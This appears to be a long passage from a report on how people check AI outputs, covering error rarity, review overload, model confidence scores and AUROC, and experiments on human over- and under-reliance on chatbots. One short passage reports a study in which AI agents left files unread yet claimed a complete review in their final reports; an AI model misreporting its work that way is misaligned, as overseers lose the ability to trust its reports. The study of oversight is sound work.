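Errors were common in most of these experiments. In the radiologists' test set, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and about a quarter of the scores Dong's team used to calculate its catch rate were wrong too. A good chatbot, by contrast, might give the carer one wrong answer in fifty.

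Psychologists have found that people doing visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This low-prevalence effect occurs partly because people who keep finding nothing start to give up sooner on each image and want stronger evidence before they report anything doubtful.

The second change is partly reasonable, as the figures from Dong and colleagues show. Suppose a checker catches 44% of wrong outputs and also objects to 10% of correct ones. About 59% of the checker's objections are then justified when a quarter of the outputs are wrong, but only about 8% are when one output in fifty is wrong. A checker who finds that so few objections are justified will probably object less often, and will then miss more errors.

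The things people check for can be far more common in tests than in practice. Half the mammograms in a reader study by Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, came from women with cancer. In a large Swedish screening trial that Sánchez describes, standard reading found cancer in 5 of every 1,000 women. Reading a chatbot's answer is a different activity from scanning an image, so rarity may affect catch rates more or less there. But a test with many planted errors may well overstate the share people would catch when a model seldom makes any.

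Rarer errors are still an improvement overall. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 10% to 2%. In 1,000 outputs, a user who catches 60% of errors would have missed 40 of the original 100. With the better model, she would miss at most 20, even if she caught none. But her checking becomes less valuable, because it takes as much time as before and finds far fewer errors.

A good triage rule could counteract the effect by concentrating errors in the outputs that people check. In the first section's example, 10% of all outputs were wrong, compared with 23% of those the rule flagged. People who checked only the flagged outputs would find errors more often and might stay more alert. An instruction to verify everything doesn't have this advantage. An organisation could also plant known errors among the outputs its staff review, which would make errors less rare and let it measure how many its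 staff catch.

### What happens to review when output doubles

Generative AI also increases the amount of material that people have to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. After ten months, the number of pull requests per developer had nearly doubled, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

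Each reviewer's load also doubled. Within months, automated tools were reviewing more changes than people were, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the rates at which developers later reversed changes or fixed them after acceptance did not rise.

The constant reversal rate may mean that the lost human review hadn't been catching much, or that the automated tools replaced it successfully. But a constant rate on twice the output still means about twice as many reversals, and developers only reverse a change after somebody notices a problem. Errors that both reviewers and users overlook don't appear in the figures. The company also had unusually good conditions for using AI, including no limits on how much its developers could use the tools. The study is reasonable evidence that doubling output need not immediately raise the rate of visible faults,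 but it doesn't show how many errors the reviewers caught.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in human review in public code from organisations that develop AI. Somebody other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Among contributors they call "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. That group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the AI tools in question were in use, so some of the difference comes from who these people are and how they already worked.

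Human review can therefore remain official policy while each document gets less of it. Georgia's standard requires qualified staff to review all AI content before official use. But if an agency uses AI to produce twice as many documents with the same number of reviewers, each document gets half the attention.

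## Using the AI's own confidence to sort its answers

Reviewers who can check only some of an AI's outputs need a way to pick the ones most likely to be wrong. One rule is to trust an answer when the AI is confident in it. The carer could apply it by asking the chatbot how confident it is. Unlike a list of tasks, this rule can lead someone to trust one answer and check another, even when both are answers to the same kind of question. It works only if the AI reports more confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

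### Where a confidence score comes from

The simplest signal is the model's stated confidence. The user asks for an answer and a number from 0 to 100 for how likely the answer is to be right. The model generates this number the same way it generates any other text, so the number isn't guaranteed to match how often its answers are right.

When a model declines to answer, users get a cruder signal of its confidence without having to ask for one. On Artificial Analysis's factual test, Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the best overall score, which penalises wrong answers.

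Another signal is agreement among repeated answers, which researchers call self-consistency. Software submits the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and reports the share in the largest group. If four out of five answers agree, the score is 80%. Guesses often vary from one attempt to the next, so disagreement is a useful warning. The carer could do this herself by asking the question in five new chats. But if the chatbot applies English rules to Scottish questions every time, its answers will agree and still be wrong.

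A trained predictor can catch some repeated mistakes. Researchers collect a model's answers to questions with known solutions, mark each answer right or wrong, and train a second model to predict the mark from the question, the reasoning and the answer. This requires a large set of marked answers, which the carer doesn't have.

### Calibration and discrimination

A score is calibrated if answers with a stated confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time. It discriminates if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. Suppose two chatbots each answer 100 benefit questions and get 80 right:

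| Chatbot | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| B | 99% | 75 | 70 | 5 |
| B | 90% | 25 | 10 | 15 |

Chatbot A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a user choose which answers to check first. Chatbot B is badly overconfident, with an average stated confidence of 97%, but a user who checks only the 25 answers it marked 90% will see 15 of its 20 errors.

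The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Chatbot A's AUROC is 0.5 and Chatbot B's is 0.81.

Relabelling cannot help A, but anyone with records of B's past answers could fix B's calibration by changing 99% to 93% and 90% to 40%. B's AUROC would stay at 0.81 because the order of the answers would not change.

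Sorting answers takes discrimination, but deciding what to do with them, for example by using a cut-off such as "trust anything above 95%", also takes calibration. With a 60% catch rate, the carer should check answers whose chance of being right is between about 75% and 96%. If she took B's numbers literally, she would accept the answers marked 99% and check those marked 90%. Given how often those answers are actually right, she should check the ones marked 99% and work out the ones marked 90% herself.

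### Do models know which tasks they can do?

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated how many it would solve. Most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to be better at telling the two apart, while the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend. Even so, most Claude models were worse at telling them apart than several GPT and Llama models.

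In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline each of nine tasks in a row, gaining a dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. The researchers picked tasks so that a model could solve about half of them. After failing some tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. Sonnet's AUROC did not improve, so it had become more cautious without getting better at predicting which tasks it would solve.

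The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning in these two experiments, because a model could otherwise solve a task before estimating its chance of success. In a third experiment, on longer programming tasks, reasoning models predicted their success no better than non-reasoning models.

Models released since then have had similar trouble with long tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models write code for 100 difficult software tasks, then asked a fresh copy of each model to review the code and estimate its chance of being correct. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. They then had it attempt them, and counted 87 conjectures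 after excluding unsuitable ones.

| Study | Model | Average stated chance of success | Actual success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |
| Khaitan and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% | 0.71 |

The mathematics model was almost as overconfident as Gemini 3 Pro, but it was the best of the four at ranking its answers. It solved 4 of the 17 conjectures that it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only 17 problems would do well to start with those, though most attempts would probably fail. These rates are rough because the model solved only nine conjectures in all.

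In Kaddour's study, all three models were slightly better at predicting which code would be good when they had seen only the task than when they had read the finished code. This may be because plausible code raised their confidence, although the differences could be due to chance. Telling the models to look for bugs when reviewing the code lowered their confidence. For GPT-5.2 Codex, confidence fell by about the same amount on good and bad code, so its calibration improved but its ability to distinguish the two did not. For the other two models, it fell more on bad code, which is what a user would want, but these differences could also be due to chance.

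An AI agent's report that it has finished a job is another confidence signal. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), researchers asked 12 models to review sets of files. The agents left some files unread in 68% of runs, and in 80% of those runs they either claimed a complete review in their final report or didn't mention the unread files.

### The same number means different things

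Results on shorter tasks vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which only someone who had been at a particular place could answer. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer at 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score expected from guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so it doesn't isolate how well a model judges its own answers, and one volunteer is a weak basis for comparing models with people.

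In at least one task, detecting AI-generated portraits, models have improved faster at matching their average confidence to their accuracy than at being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that most models tested in June were overconfident, some by almost 30 percentage points. The average confidence of GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, was only 0.1 points away from its accuracy. But it was on average only 8.5 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, which is close to Chatbot A's gap.

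*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested whether models could name the author of a text. Claude Fable 5.2 was closer to an underconfident version of Chatbot B. It was right 27% of the time but stated an average confidence of 17.5%. It stated a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers. Of those, 87% were right, compared with about 7% of the rest. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 5% of the time but stated an average confidence of 43%. Its figures imply that even the answers it marked 80% or more were right at most about half the time. An answer that one model marks 25% could therefore deserve more trust than an answer that another marks 80%.

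Fable's predecessor did much worse on a different task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found only a weak link between Claude Fable 5's confidence and whether it was right. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no link, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 tended to be more confident when they were wrong.

A single cut-off can therefore miss most wrong answers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six laboratories answered questions for which the researchers had buried the evidence. The models gave 72% of their wrong answers a confidence of 80% or more, so a rule of trusting every answer at or above 80% would have caught only the other 28%.

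### Hard questions or wrong answers

A good AUROC can also be misleading when the test mixes easy and hard questions. A chatbot might state 95% confidence in every answer about capital cities and 70% in every answer about benefits, and be right more often about capitals. Its AUROC over all the questions would be good, even though its confidence didn't separate right benefit answers from wrong ones. The carer would learn only that benefit questions are hard, which she could have learned from a list of tasks.

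*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested these two abilities separately by having two small models repeatedly attempt the same simulated household tasks. Early in an attempt, the models' confidence distinguished easier tasks from harder ones well, with an AUROC of about 0.83. For distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task, the AUROC was only 0.61 for one model and 0.46 for the other. The gap may be narrower in current models, which are larger and newer than those tested.

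Larger models may still have little special knowledge of themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that frontier models predicted their own behaviour no better than smaller models did. The frontier models' predictions also fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. Frontier models seem to have a better general idea of how AI assistants behave, which could help them recognise a hard question but not their own mistakes.

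Shi and colleagues, whose raters answered questions with and without AI help, avoided this problem by calculating AUROC within each of five datasets and averaging the results. For Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, agreement among five of its answers scored 0.70 and a trained predictor scored 0.73, a difference that could be due to chance. The predictor did clearly better on safety questions, where the model often repeated the same wrong answer. Both practical signals missed much of what was predictable, since a method that used the correctness of the model's other four answers to the same question scored 0.86.

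### Choosing between a person and the AI

The same study tested whether confidence could be used to choose between AI and human answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3% of the items. Groups of three raters without AI help were right on another 12.7%. Choosing correctly between the two every time would therefore have given 78.0% accuracy.

The researchers tried three automatic policies:

- Use whichever answer has the higher confidence after rescaling.
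- Use the human answer when the AI's confidence is below a cut-off.
- Use both confidence scores to predict whether each side is right, then pick the likelier one.

They tested these in 260 configurations, combining different datasets, confidence signals, rescaling methods and human-model pairings. Even when they picked the best policy for each configuration after seeing the results, the average was 0.3 percentage points below the better of the people or the model alone. That comparison is demanding because an organisation may not know in advance whether its staff or the AI will do better. Across all test items, using self-consistency to choose between Sonnet and unaided raters scored 67.9%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. Choosing perfectly between them would have scored 79.1%.

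The models' stated confidence partly separated their right answers from their wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini 3 Flash. But it couldn't show whether a person would do better, since some questions are hard for everybody. When no more than three of Sonnet's five answers agreed and only one side was right, people were right more often on questions about culture (33 to 17), but Sonnet was right more often on reasoning puzzles (17 to 11). Agreement among the raters was an even weaker guide to whether they were right, with an AUROC of 0.64.

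Confident errors caused the opposite problem. In each of 39 cases involving dangerous instructions to a household robot, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times while people got it right. Choosing by self-consistency kept Sonnet's answer in all 39. With Gemini, one policy always chose the AI's answer, so it missed all 418 errors that the raters could have corrected.

Shi's team also tested something close to a written triage rule. They instructed GPT-5.4-mini to read each question and leave it to the AI unless it matched one of five patterns where people had the advantage. These included facts about named people that a web search would settle, signs of everyday fraud, and judgments about what people find funny. The patterns came from an earlier study, so they had more evidence behind them than most charts do.

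Averaged over eight datasets, this rule scored 1.1 points below using the AI for everything, a difference that could be due to chance, and 15 points below a perfect chooser. When the researchers added eight worked examples to the instructions, GPT-5.4-mini, which applied the rule, changed its verdict on 20 of 54 logic puzzles, classing them as mechanical work under one version and as formal reasoning under the other. People might apply the rule better, but patterns that seemed sensible and came from real data still didn't hold for new questions.

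### Showing the confidence to people

Software can also show the AI's confidence and let users decide whether to accept its answer. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* with 100 students, who each solved ten puzzles by working out which panel was missing from a pattern. Twenty students worked alone and the rest saw an AI's answer, which was wrong on four puzzles. One group of 20 also saw the probability the AI gave to each option, and another saw a written explanation.

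Students who saw probabilities rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one in 37.5% of cases (30 of 80), compared with 16.2% (13 of 80) for those who saw explanations. A test across all four groups with AI help fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = .055). The two groups also got answers from different AI models, so the errors shown to one group may have been easier to spot. Students who saw probabilities also agreed with the AI slightly less often when it was right.

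A second experiment, with 80 students and questions from the American law school admission test, reversed the result. Students corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors when they saw explanations and 35.0% when they saw probabilities. Overall, the group with explanations got 72.5% of the questions right and the group with probabilities got 47.0%, below the AI's own 60%. Cohen and colleagues note that ChatGPT-5, which supplied these probabilities, often gave very high ones to wrong answers, which makes errors harder to find. In the puzzles, the AI had more often spread its probabilities over several options.

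The puzzle experiment also suggests that a simple rule might use good probabilities better than people do. The researchers calculated what would have happened if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top option was far enough ahead of the next, and otherwise kept the student's answer. This would have scored 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the students who saw the probabilities. They calculated this afterwards from the same students' answers, so the rule needs testing on new people. Shi's much larger set of comparisons suggests the gain would be smaller.

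### Predicting errors from the question

The ability scales described earlier can help predict whether an AI will answer correctly without relying on the AI's own confidence. Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical program to relate questions' ratings on these scales to a particular AI's past successes and failures. A language model automatically rates each new question, and the program estimates the AI's chance of getting it right.

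An organisation could send a question to a stronger model or a person when the estimated chance of a correct answer is too low. The predictor is trained on results from the particular AI it will be used on, unlike the five patterns that Shi's team wrote down.

A rule on a card has no such record and can't combine 18 ratings, and a user would struggle to make the ratings consistently. But the predictor uses only the question, so it gives a right answer and a wrong answer to that question the same chance of being correct. The company that runs the carer's chatbot could afford to train a predictor for each new model, and could put a warning beside questions its model often gets wrong.

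## What people do when an AI answer is in front of them

A warning beside an answer would help the carer only if it changed what she did next. Without a warning or chart, she might copy the chatbot's figure onto the form, check it, or ignore it. Experiments show that people without a rule rely on AI too much in some situations and too little in others.

### Adopting wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

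Participants solved seven problems. Those with AI could consult a chatbot built into the page, but they didn't have to. On each problem, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. The first of three experiments had 359 participants:

| Condition | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available and right | 71.0% |
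| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

Participants with access to AI opened the chat on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed 93% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for participants without access, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not clearly less confident.

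Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with "cognitive offloading", in which a person uses a tool, such as a calculator, as part of her own reasoning. Across all three experiments, when people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73% of the time, which Shaw and Nave classified as surrender.

That figure probably overstates the AI's influence. The chatbot gave the wrong answer that people tend to think of by themselves, and participants without AI got more than half of the problems wrong. Someone who had already settled on 10 cents before seeing the chatbot agree was not influenced by it. The 14-point fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm, because it compares people whose AI was wrong with people who had no AI. If the AI made no difference on problems where participants didn't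 open the chat, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the problems where they did.

These participants rejected 20% of the wrong answers they saw and 7% of the right ones. In the carer's calculation, checking was often a poor choice at a 20% catch rate. But nobody had told these participants to check, so their rate is closer to what people do by default than to the best they could do.

Even so, keeping participants away from the chatbot would have been a mistake unless it was very bad. If their behaviour stayed the same at other error rates, access to the chatbot would raise their average accuracy whenever it was right more than about 36% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would solve about 69 problems in 100. The AI would have had the right answer to about 28 of the 31 they got wrong, and they would have missed it mostly because they hadn't asked. Participants would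 probably consult such a good AI more often, but the calculation shows that a few striking cases of overreliance can distract from the larger loss caused by not using the AI's correct answers.

### Time limits, rewards and feedback

The carer may be tired or in a hurry when she reads the chatbot's answer. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per problem. On problems without AI, the time limit reduced accuracy from 47% to 33%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the time limit reduced accuracy from 80% to 71% when the chatbot was right and from 20% to 12% when it was wrong.

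Shaw and Nave conclude that a correct AI can reduce the effect of time pressure, but this seems true only of people who chose to use it regularly. In their pooled analysis of the three experiments, which included everyone with access to the AI, time pressure lowered scores by 13.5 points when the AI was right, the same as with no AI.

The third experiment tested whether people do better when they are paid for accuracy. Half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right.

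| Condition | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| AI available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

With rewards and feedback, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% without them, and followed 92% of its right answers, compared with 88%. They became better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than just trusting the AI less, and a triage rule should produce the same kind of improvement.

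People given rewards and feedback still did much worse with a wrong AI answer than with no AI. The gap was 19 points, compared with 12 points for people without them. The no-AI figures come from only one problem per person, so the two gaps may not really differ, but there is no sign that rewards and feedback reduced the harm.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Feedback would have shown participants within a few problems that the chatbot made mistakes. The carer gets no such quick feedback. The benefits office might reject her claim weeks later, and nobody may ever tell her about a benefit the chatbot left out.

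People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, and people who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test were generally less likely to do so. A rule that depends on users' own doubts may therefore be least helpful to the people most easily misled.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

When the verdict from Tiulkanov's chart is "unsafe", the user has to do without the chatbot's answer and may have no other. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how willing people are to leave a question unanswered. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always say "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

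The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online, so a language model would probably invent an answer. They used a small model, Step 3.5 Flash, which was wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could consult the model. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so the second experiment used its recorded answers. In that experiment, participants without AI declined 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for those with AI.

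People usually have good reason to follow an AI that is usually right, and less need to say "I don't know" when they have one. Marcoccia and colleagues used an AI that was nearly always wrong, which separated the effect of having an answer available from the benefit of having a good one. They argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain their result.

This is only partly convincing, because participants didn't know how bad the model was. Most people have seen chatbots answer film questions correctly, and in the first two experiments there was no penalty for a wrong answer. Using the model's answer could have been a reasonable strategy that happened to fail.

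Giving up right answers because of AI is harder to excuse. In a later experiment, participants without AI answered 28% of the questions correctly, and those with AI only 10%. Some people with AI must have accepted the model's wrong answer over one they knew or could have worked out. The group with AI was also far more confident, at 76 out of 100 compared with 30 for the group without it.

Under the researchers' marking scheme, one of the three recorded answers about the colour of a cartoon turtle was acceptable, and one about the football kit may have been. Someone who copied every recorded answer would therefore have scored about 6% to 11%. Participants who had these answers and no money at stake scored 7% to 11%.

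These experiments provide little evidence about how AI affects accuracy on average, because the researchers chose questions the model would get wrong. The researchers also tested the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three got the hardest question wrong, which was about a car in an Italian comedy, but they often got the others right. Participants using one of those models might have been more accurate than the people who had no AI. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right, which would mostly be a good thing in that case.

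### When the answer matters

The first question in Tiulkanov's chart is whether it matters if the output is true. Marcoccia and colleagues made it matter for some participants by paying them 10 cents for each right answer and taking away 10 cents for each wrong one, with no penalty for answering "I don't know."

| How participants got the AI's answer | Money at stake | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
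|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| On request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| On request, with payment reminders | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request, with payment reminders | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI were more accurate in all three experiments when money was at stake. Where they had to request the AI's answer, they also requested it less often. When a reminder of the payments appeared beside every question, for example, they requested it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. The reminders are probably the condition most like having a chart on the desk. In that experiment, people said "I don't know" more often when money was at stake, both with and without AI.

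But people with AI and money at stake still said "I don't know" much less often than people without AI. Under the payment rule, anyone who said "I don't know" to every question would have lost nothing. People with AI lost an average of about 6 cents per question, compared with about 1 cent or less for people without AI.

Reminding people that the truth matters therefore seems to help, but not enough. The sums were small, and the risk of a wrong benefit claim might make the carer more cautious than a 10-cent penalty would. But losing money is a stronger reason to be careful than ticking a box on a chart, so the chart's first question might have even less effect than the payments did.

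### Getting little from a better AI

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes the opposite problem in a trial with 50 American physicians in late 2023. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 along with their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference works, and half had only the usual resources. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, their final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders marked every part without knowing which group the physician was in.

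Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 4 points worse to 8 points better, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the cases. After statistical adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than physicians without it, with a wide interval of 2 to 30 points.

The physicians with GPT-4 therefore missed most of what it could have added. As Sánchez points out, the trial didn't measure why. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression. They may also have asked poor questions, since they had no training and 14 of the 50 had used such a chatbot at most once. The researchers, by contrast, had refined their own prompt over several attempts. The scoring could also have contributed, because it rewarded full lists of evidence, which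 a model can write faster than a busy physician.

Each explanation would call for a different remedy. A rule about when to accept an output can help physicians who reject good suggestions, but not those whose prompts never produce them. A chart that only labelled GPT-4 "safe" or "unsafe" for diagnosis would have made little difference, because access to GPT-4 hardly changed the physicians' scores.

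The result also doesn't apply to all medical work. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 physicians, those who had GPT-4 scored higher on open-ended questions about managing patients than those with only conventional resources. Expertise doesn't always make people resist AI, either. The radiologists described earlier often followed wrong suggestions.

### People and AI compared with either alone

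*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, before most research on chatbots. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores usually vary) better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

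The outcome depended heavily on which was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Cabrera's team tested people on three tasks with the same interface and an equally accurate AI, and Vaccaro and colleagues use two of them as an illustration:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
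|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, people must have rejected right advice more often than they corrected wrong advice, because otherwise people and AI together would have done at least as well as the AI alone. The opposite was true for the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. If so, a rule that leaves this choice to users will work best for those who are already good at the task and so need the AI least.

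People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone at choosing among fixed options, but slightly better at creating something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, because only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved them. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no clear difference.

The pattern in the 2024 analysis also appears in newer research on generative AI, despite an earlier sign that the problem might be fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss compared with the better partner when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, then examined 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the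 better of people alone or AI alone. That loss shrinks to 0.20 without the most unusual experiments.

The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers measure the AI alone. AI agents also did most of the reviewing, and the team checked only 30 papers at each stage. The team included only peer-reviewed work, so many of the experiments probably used models that are now old.

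In the newer analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the work. This suggests that setting rules beforehand for who does what may work better than having a person review every AI answer and choose whether to accept it. However, the finding comes from comparing different experiments, which may have differed in other ways too.

### Before and after the answer appears

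A user may answer a rule's questions differently once she has seen an output. Before opening the chatbot, the carer would probably admit that she doesn't know the Scottish rules. After reading four fluent paragraphs, she may feel that she understands them, even if the paragraphs describe the English ones. Film-quiz participants with AI differed greatly in confidence from those without it, which supports this. But they were rating their answers, not their ability to check an answer, and nobody seems to have asked people a chart's questions both before and after seeing an output.

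The carer should therefore decide, before she sees the AI's answer, how serious a mistake would be for her, whether she already knows the answer, and what she could check it against. A strength of Tiulkanov's chart is that all three of its questions can be answered then. His instruction to verify every word is more likely to fail, because she has to follow it after the AI's answer has made her more confident. It would be harder to skip if she had already chosen a specific check, such as finding the figure on the Scottish government's page.

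A user can answer some questions only after seeing the output, such as whether it names a source and whether that source supports it. These questions should be about something the user can look up. "Does the linked page give this amount for Scotland?" is a better question than "Are you confident in this answer?" because a wrong answer can make the user more confident without changing what the page says.

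In an interview for *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw gives related advice to people who want to protect their skills or critical thinking, which is to form their own answer first and then use AI to challenge or refine it. Writing that answer down would also give the carer a record of her initial view, even if it was only "I don't know". But answering first takes effort, and the re-arrest experiment described earlier suggests that it may not help her choose which AI answers to trust.

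Sometimes the AI's answer appears before the user has had a chance to answer. In the last film experiment, it appeared unprompted beside every question, and participants again almost never answered "I don't know". Search engines now often place an AI summary above their results. If the carer types her question into one of them, she may read an AI answer before she has decided whether to use AI. A chart about when to open a chatbot would then come too late to help her.

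## Trials of warnings, training and taught rules

A warning or a link to a source can appear beside an AI answer, so the carer can see it even if she never decided to consult an AI. Researchers have tested both, as well as forced pauses, classes, and rules learned from past errors. All of these are meant to help people decide which AI answers to rely on, though none is a flow chart.

### Warnings

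Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three additions to AI advice with 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. One group saw ordinary advice with an explanation. Each of the other groups saw one of these changes:

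- A disclaimer told them to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".
- Coloured highlighting marked words that the model had been unsure of when it wrote them.
- The advice implied an answer without stating it, so participants had to work out which one it supported.

The researchers made the advice on the law school questions correct half the time. The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

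| Type of advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer implied | 58% | 37% |

Participants followed wrong advice less often with each of the three changes. With highlighting or an implied answer, they also followed right advice less often, although those differences could be due to chance. Bo and colleagues measure appropriate reliance by dividing the first column by the second, and only the disclaimer clearly improved this ratio.

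That success could be due to chance, since it is one of 36 comparisons in the main results and about two of those would be statistically significant by chance alone. The disclaimer didn't clearly improve final accuracy on the law school questions, and none of the changes improved appropriate reliance on the bean task. Each participant saw the disclaimer only four times, and people who use a chatbot regularly may learn to ignore it.

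*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on how people respond to AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another by Spearing and colleagues, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by particular false statements.

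The review separates doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Most experiments measure only reliance, so when a warning fails, they can't show whether people ignored it, believed it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error.

### Why overreliance can fall without better decisions

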